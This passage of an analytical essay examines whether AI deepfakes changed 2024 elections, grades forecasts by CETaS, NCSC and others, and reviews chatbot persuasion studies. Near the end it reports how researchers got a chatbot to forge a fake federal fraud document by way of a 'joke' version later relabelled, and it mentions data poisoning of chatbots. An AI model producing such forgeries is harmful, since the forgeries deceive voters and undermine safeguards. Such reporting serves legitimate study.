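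These fakes averaged 3.6 million views if they were published in the week before a major campaign event, and 1.5 million otherwise. Views peaked at 79.9 million on 21 July, the day Biden withdrew. A few very popular posts raise such averages, and a view may be only a glance, but these figures are still far higher than the tens of thousands of views for the Streeting videos.

The deepfakes also came in a burst. Six days in mid-August account for 149 of the 231, while the median day had none. The team connects this to the Democratic convention of 19 to 22 August. Another possible cause, which also fits the timing, is that X had just released Grok-2, a chatbot that let paying users make images of politicians with few restrictions.

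Of the fakes, 52% showed Republicans, 36% showed Democrats, and the rest showed both. These shares don't establish which party gained, since an AI-generated picture of Trump may well flatter him. Like other researchers, the team warns that its collection probably misses fakes shared in private networks and fakes that fact-checkers never flagged.

The dataset makes it harder to argue that hardly anyone saw the American fakes. The case for a small effect therefore depends mainly on evidence from outside CETaS that such material does little to persuade people.

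### Slovakia and Romania

The fake recording in Slovakia is the usual example of a deepfake that might have decided an election. Robert Fico's party, Smer, won about 23% of the vote in September 2023, against 18% for Progressive Slovakia. If the two parties had otherwise tied, the recording would have had to move about 2.5% of all voters from Progressive Slovakia to Smer within days.

Part of the surprise on election night came from exit polls that wrongly put Progressive Slovakia ahead. The recording can't easily explain that error, because exit polls ask people how they have just voted, and their answers should already reflect any votes the recording changed. The polls before the vote had shown a close race, and a five-point gap is within their ordinary error. The available data could neither confirm nor exclude an effect of a point or two.

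Romania's presidential election came too late for the CETaS reports. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, came first in the opening round on 24 November 2024 with about 23%. This was the kind of gap between expected and actual results that CETaS had looked for in May. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December.

The court's ruling cited undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in the campaign. But the intelligence documents that the Romanian government declassified before the ruling mostly describe astroturfing through coordinated TikTok accounts and hidden advertising by paid influencers, neither of which requires generative AI. No particular deepfake was central to the case, and the court didn't estimate how many votes the campaign had changed. On this evidence, online manipulation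 may have swayed the Romanian election, but the case is a poor example of AI-generated disinformation doing so.

Stockwell's statement to Parliament in January 2025 covers election results "across 2024", but both CETaS reports he cites to support it appeared before the Romanian vote.

### The missing platform data

Many of these gaps exist because only social media companies have records of which accounts a fake reached, how long people watched it and what else they saw that day. With this data, researchers could study people who saw a fake without sharing it, as well as those who shared it. If they also surveyed a sample of those users before and after, they could compare people who saw a fake with similar people who didn't. The NYU team asks for something simpler, an extra column in the advertising archives that records whether an ad used AI.

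Researchers' access to platform data has been getting worse. According to Brennen and colleagues, X and Facebook have eliminated or severely cut back the tools that once gave it to independent researchers. The legal duty that CETaS proposed would reverse this only in part. As Carter describes it in *Researchers Urge for Safeguards Against Future AI Election Threats*, the duty would cover "identified harmful disinformation campaigns", so researchers would still have trouble finding campaigns that nobody had identified. Stockwell's appeal was broader. Immediately after telling readers to be reassured, he wrote that researchers "must urgently be given better access to social media platform data".

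## Which forecasts of an AI election came true?

Before the 2024 elections, forecasters predicted that people would use AI in campaigns, that they would use it on a huge scale, that it would change results, or that it would erode voters' trust. Many warnings combined these predictions. The forecasts of use came true within months, but the expected flood of AI deception did not arrive, and nobody has shown that AI changed a national result. The forecasts about trust are the hardest to judge.

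### Use and scale

The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, made the most careful forecast. In November 2023, it assessed that people would "almost certainly" use large language models to fabricate content before the next general election (NCSC, 2023). In British intelligence assessments, that phrase means a probability of at least 95%. The CopyCop articles confirmed the forecast, since leftover prompts in the text showed that a language model had been used.

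Similar cases occurred abroad. Microsoft traced deepfake videos in Taiwan's January 2024 election to an operation based in China. According to Carr and Köhler of the Munich Security Conference, this was the first time the company had confirmed that a state had used AI-generated material to influence a foreign election. A University at Buffalo article reports that investigators in Ghana found 171 fake accounts, generated with ChatGPT, that promoted one party and smeared the opposition leader.

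NCSC also expected "hyper-realistic bots" to make disinformation easier to spread, and thought deepfake campaigns would probably become more advanced. These claims are harder to grade. Most of the suspicious accounts in the British campaign behaved like ordinary bots, and NCSC did not say how to measure "advanced".

Forecasts of scale were less accurate. Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023) described a "near-certain rise in misinformation" and cited estimates that AI content could soon make up 99% or more of the information on the internet. In the elections, older methods remained far more common. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their review of 78 cases for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cite evidence that cheap fakes were over 20 times as common as deepfakes in Bangladesh. Candidates in India, Indonesia and Pakistan used AI heavily, but mostly for their own messages, for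 example to address voters in languages they didn't speak.

### Changed results and lost trust

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Its article *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) warned that they "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies", trigger unrest and increase distrust of media and government. The Forum thought AI would magnify the problem, but ranked the adverse effects of AI in general only 29th for the same period.

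Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, likened AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb" in early 2024. After the European Parliament elections that June, the Commission began investigating whether AI had influenced them, Anderson (2024) reported in *We are in the epicentre of the information war, says Jourova*. ANSA's *EP poll not deepfake Armageddon some media predicted* (2024) reported that researchers at the University of Texas at Austin had concluded by October that the vote was no "deepfake Armageddon", though they still thought deepfakes risked undermining trust in the political system.

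Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, made the boldest forecast in a widely viewed 2023 talk, predicting that "2024 will be the last human election". According to The Connector's *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right*, he and his colleague Tristan Harris reasoned that in later elections, "whoever has the greater compute power will win". Taken literally, the prediction is about elections after 2024, so the 2024 results can't refute it.

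The Abundance Institute's *Part V*, a review of the American campaign, nevertheless treats Raskin's forecast as unfounded. The institute collected about 46,000 news articles and identified 19 incidents, nearly half of which did not involve generative AI. It found no evidence that AI had harmed the process or the outcome. The claim about the process is a stretch, because the 19 incidents include the New Hampshire robocall, which told people not to vote. The institute was also reassured that every AI incident was followed by fact-checking, but it found the incidents by looking for stories that several websites had carried, so it could not have counted a fake that no journalist noticed.

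### The sceptics

In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) expected AI to have "at best modest effects". They argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, since plenty was already online and most people saw very little of it. Because people read far more reliable content than misleading content, they calculated that AI would have to raise the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for misleading content to gain more overall. They noted that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies.

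Kapoor and Narayanan made a more specific forecast in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in June 2023. They expected "many more deepfakes" in the 2024 campaign but doubted that AI would make disinformation radically more effective, because AI makes fakes cheaper to produce but not cheaper to distribute. Their example was a crude AI image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which briefly moved the stock market that spring. The hoaxer had a verified Twitter account that looked like a news organisation's, and an old photograph of a bombing might have worked just as well.

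The outcome fits both forecasts, but it was a weak test of them because polls and counts of viral cases could have revealed a large effect but not a small one. The reasoning about distribution also needs a qualification, since Elon Musk's repost gave the Harris parody a huge audience at no cost to its maker.

### CETaS's own timeline

In May 2024, CETaS expected smears and deceptive advertising before polling day, false voting information on the day, and premature declarations of a winner and fake claims of fraud afterwards. The forecast of smears and deceptive advertising came true in Britain and America, but it was the easiest to make because fake clips of Keir Starmer had circulated months earlier.

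The timeline's other forecasts were less accurate in 2024. In January 2025, Stockwell still described voter suppression by deepfake and fabricated evidence of fraud as risks for future elections, which suggests he had seen little of either in Britain. The closest American case was a set of videos about rigged votes and destroyed ballots, which appeared on X on 4 and 5 November. Their makers had added an FBI watermark and television news graphics. According to the Abundance Institute, the videos had fewer than 7,000 views, and it's unclear whether AI was used to make them.

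*Grades for the main forecasts. "Consistent" means that the evidence fits the forecast but could not have ruled out a small effect.*

| Source | Date | Claim | Could it be tested? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raskin | Spring 2023 | 2024 will be the "last human election" | No, "human election" has no definition | No sign of it |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | June 2023 | Many more deepfakes, but not radically more effective disinformation | Yes for numbers, partly for effect | True for numbers, consistent for effect |
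| Axios | July 2023 | AI content could soon exceed 99% of online information | Partly, "soon" has no date | No flood in the 2024 elections |
| Simon, Altay and Mercier | 2023 | Modest effects at best | Only against a large effect | Consistent |
| NCSC | November 2023 | People will almost certainly use language models to fabricate content | Yes | True |
| NCSC | November 2023 | Deepfake campaigns will probably become more advanced | Barely | Probably true |
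| World Economic Forum | January 2024 | False information may radically disrupt several elections | Barely | Romania at most, where AI was not central |
| World Economic Forum | January 2024 | Distrust of media and government will grow | Only with surveys that isolate the cause | Individual cases, no proven trend |
| Jourová | February 2024 | AI disinformation is like an "atomic bomb" | No | No known case on that scale |
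| CETaS | May 2024 | AI smears and deceptive adverts before the vote | Yes | True |
| CETaS | May 2024 | False voting information, false winners and fake fraud claims | Yes | Few known cases in 2024 |

### Why use was easier to predict than results

A forecast that people will use AI fakes in an election comes true as soon as one person makes one. For AI to change the result, a fake must also reach undecided voters, who must believe it and still care about it on polling day. The votes it moves must outnumber both the winning margin and the votes that other fakes move the other way. Generative AI makes fakes much cheaper to produce but helps much less with the later steps, which is why the NCSC and the sceptics could both be right.

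A further fall in trust would not confirm the forecasts that AI would erode it, because trust in the media was already falling in many countries. Some voters did show the predicted confusion when they wrongly called Biden's withdrawal speech a deepfake, but there is no good estimate of how many people believed this.

Many of the warnings were also too vague to be proved wrong. "May radically disrupt" is compatible with any outcome, and the atomic bomb is a metaphor that can't be tested. A testable forecast names an event and a deadline, such as "By the end of 2024, a court will annul a national election and give the use of AI as one reason." This would have sounded alarmist in January 2024. Romania's Constitutional Court did it that December, although AI was not central to the case. A precise forecast can therefore come true even if the danger behind it isn't real, but people can at least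 argue about the facts.

Warnings about new tools also have a poor record. Kapoor and Narayanan note that OpenAI withheld its most capable GPT-2 models in 2019 partly because it feared misinformation, and that a 1912 US bill would have criminalised retouching photographs without the subject's consent. This record is a good reason to ask for more evidence when the next warning comes, though it is weak evidence about tools that work differently.

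### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

People who warned of a disaster can argue that their warnings prevented it, and there is some evidence for this. The political consultant behind the Biden robocall faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, though a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* notes that the robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Major technology companies signed an accord on deceptive election content in February 2024, and several American states banned some political deepfakes.

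According to *Generative Propaganda* (2025), influencers, political consultants and other creators try to limit legal trouble and damage to their reputations, so they tend to make their use of AI obvious or use it to promote a candidate. If so, laws and public disapproval affected how people used AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation, which emphasizes the cost of distribution, is incomplete.

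But precautions can't fully explain why there was no disaster. If they were the main reason, there should have been more damage where safeguards were weak. Carr and Köhler call the companies' efforts "somewhat piecemeal", and the burst of deepfakes that followed the release of Grok-2, which had loose restrictions, had no measurable effect on the American result.

It therefore seems fairer to fault a forecaster who said that AI would upend elections than one who said what might happen without certain precautions, as CETaS mostly did. Warnings can also do harm. Simon, Altay and Mercier cautioned in 2023 that excessive warnings about AI could reduce trust in accurate news, and some voters made a similar mistake when they decided that Mark Matlock, a real Reform candidate, did not exist.

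### What CETaS warned of next

In his January 2025 evidence, Stockwell named three risks for future elections: deepfakes that keep people from voting, false content in local races and fabricated evidence of fraud. He wrote that these "could" or "may" happen, so strictly speaking, none of these forecasts can be proved wrong. The first had already happened in New Hampshire.

Ten months later, Stockwell's *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (2025) analysed a year with more than 100 national elections. It focused on financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, and more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk. Some political parties had made matters worse, as had data poisoning, in which people plant false material for chatbots to pick up and repeat.

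The warning about voter suppression held up. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake broadcast in the style of RTÉ, the public broadcaster, announced that the election had been cancelled and appeared to show the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing, according to AI CERTs, a training company. The video combined two items from CETaS's 2024 timeline, a false withdrawal and false information about voting. Connolly won with 63% of the vote, and turnout was slightly higher than in 2018, so any effect was too small to matter.

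Stockwell's January list did not include scams. Kapoor and Narayanan had done better in 2023, when they singled out voice-cloning scams and sexual deepfakes as harms that AI did make worse, because neither needs a mass audience. The 2025 analysis starts from national elections, so it is a poor test of the warning about local races. Fabricated evidence of fraud was also not among its three main concerns.

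The US midterms of November 2026 offered a better test of the fraud warning. That summer, the Brennan Center tried to use popular AI tools to make fake images and documents supporting conspiracy theories about elections, its vice-president Lawrence Norden said in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). The researchers first asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for this material. Most chatbots refused, but Grok complied, and every image tool then produced a fair number of deceptive results, many of them convincing.

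Some safeguards were easy to get around. One ChatGPT model would not forge a federal document about a fraud cover-up, but offered a joke version from a "Department of Hypothetical Security". A faster ChatGPT model then removed the label and changed the name to the Department of Homeland Security. The chatbots were also bad at recognising AI images, including ones they had made.

The chatbots did better when the researchers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories. Every chatbot disputed every theory, even under repeated questioning, though one in three responses contained a factual error. The tests were all done before the vote, so they show what people could have made rather than what voters saw. A month after the midterms, it is too early to say how much such material circulated or whether it had any effect.

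CETaS has widened its concerns beyond elections. In February 2026, it called for a government strategy to counter AI disinformation that spreads after terror attacks and other crises, according to *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026).

### Persuasion by chatbot

The 2024 findings are mostly about fakes that spread through social media. King's College London describes two sets of experiments, published in December 2025, which suggest that conversations with chatbots are a more powerful form of influence.

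In a study published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 election, and about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before their countries' elections in 2025. The chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video adverts tested in earlier elections. The one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

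In a *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 AI models could persuade nearly 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. A model trained and prompted to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 16 points on average. More than a third of a chat's effect remained a month later. The density of factual-sounding claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive models also made more false claims.

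These numbers are points on a scale of support for a candidate, not vote shares, and someone who moves four points usually votes the same way as before. The participants were also paid, and Simon and Altay doubt that people would engage with a political chatbot the same way outside an experiment. They cite research that found traditional campaigning much easier to scale up than chatbot persuasion, because a campaign must first get voters to talk to its chatbot. In a 2024 survey they cite, only 7% of people used generative AI for political news.

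Finding an audience is becoming less of an obstacle. Norden told Hendrix that about half of Americans now use chatbots, and a quarter use them daily. Whoever controls a popular chatbot, or plants material that it repeats, would already have an audience.

Stockwell attributed the lack of effect in 2024 to low volume and like-minded audiences. Those explanations are weaker for chatbots, which are widely used and persuaded people who had supported the other candidate. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier had set aside the idea that chatbots might befriend people and then misinform them as "entirely speculative".

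Lin and colleagues also found no sign that misleading claims made their chatbots more persuasive. A chatbot could therefore win votes with mostly accurate arguments in private conversations. A count of viral cases would not include those conversations, even if they decided an election.
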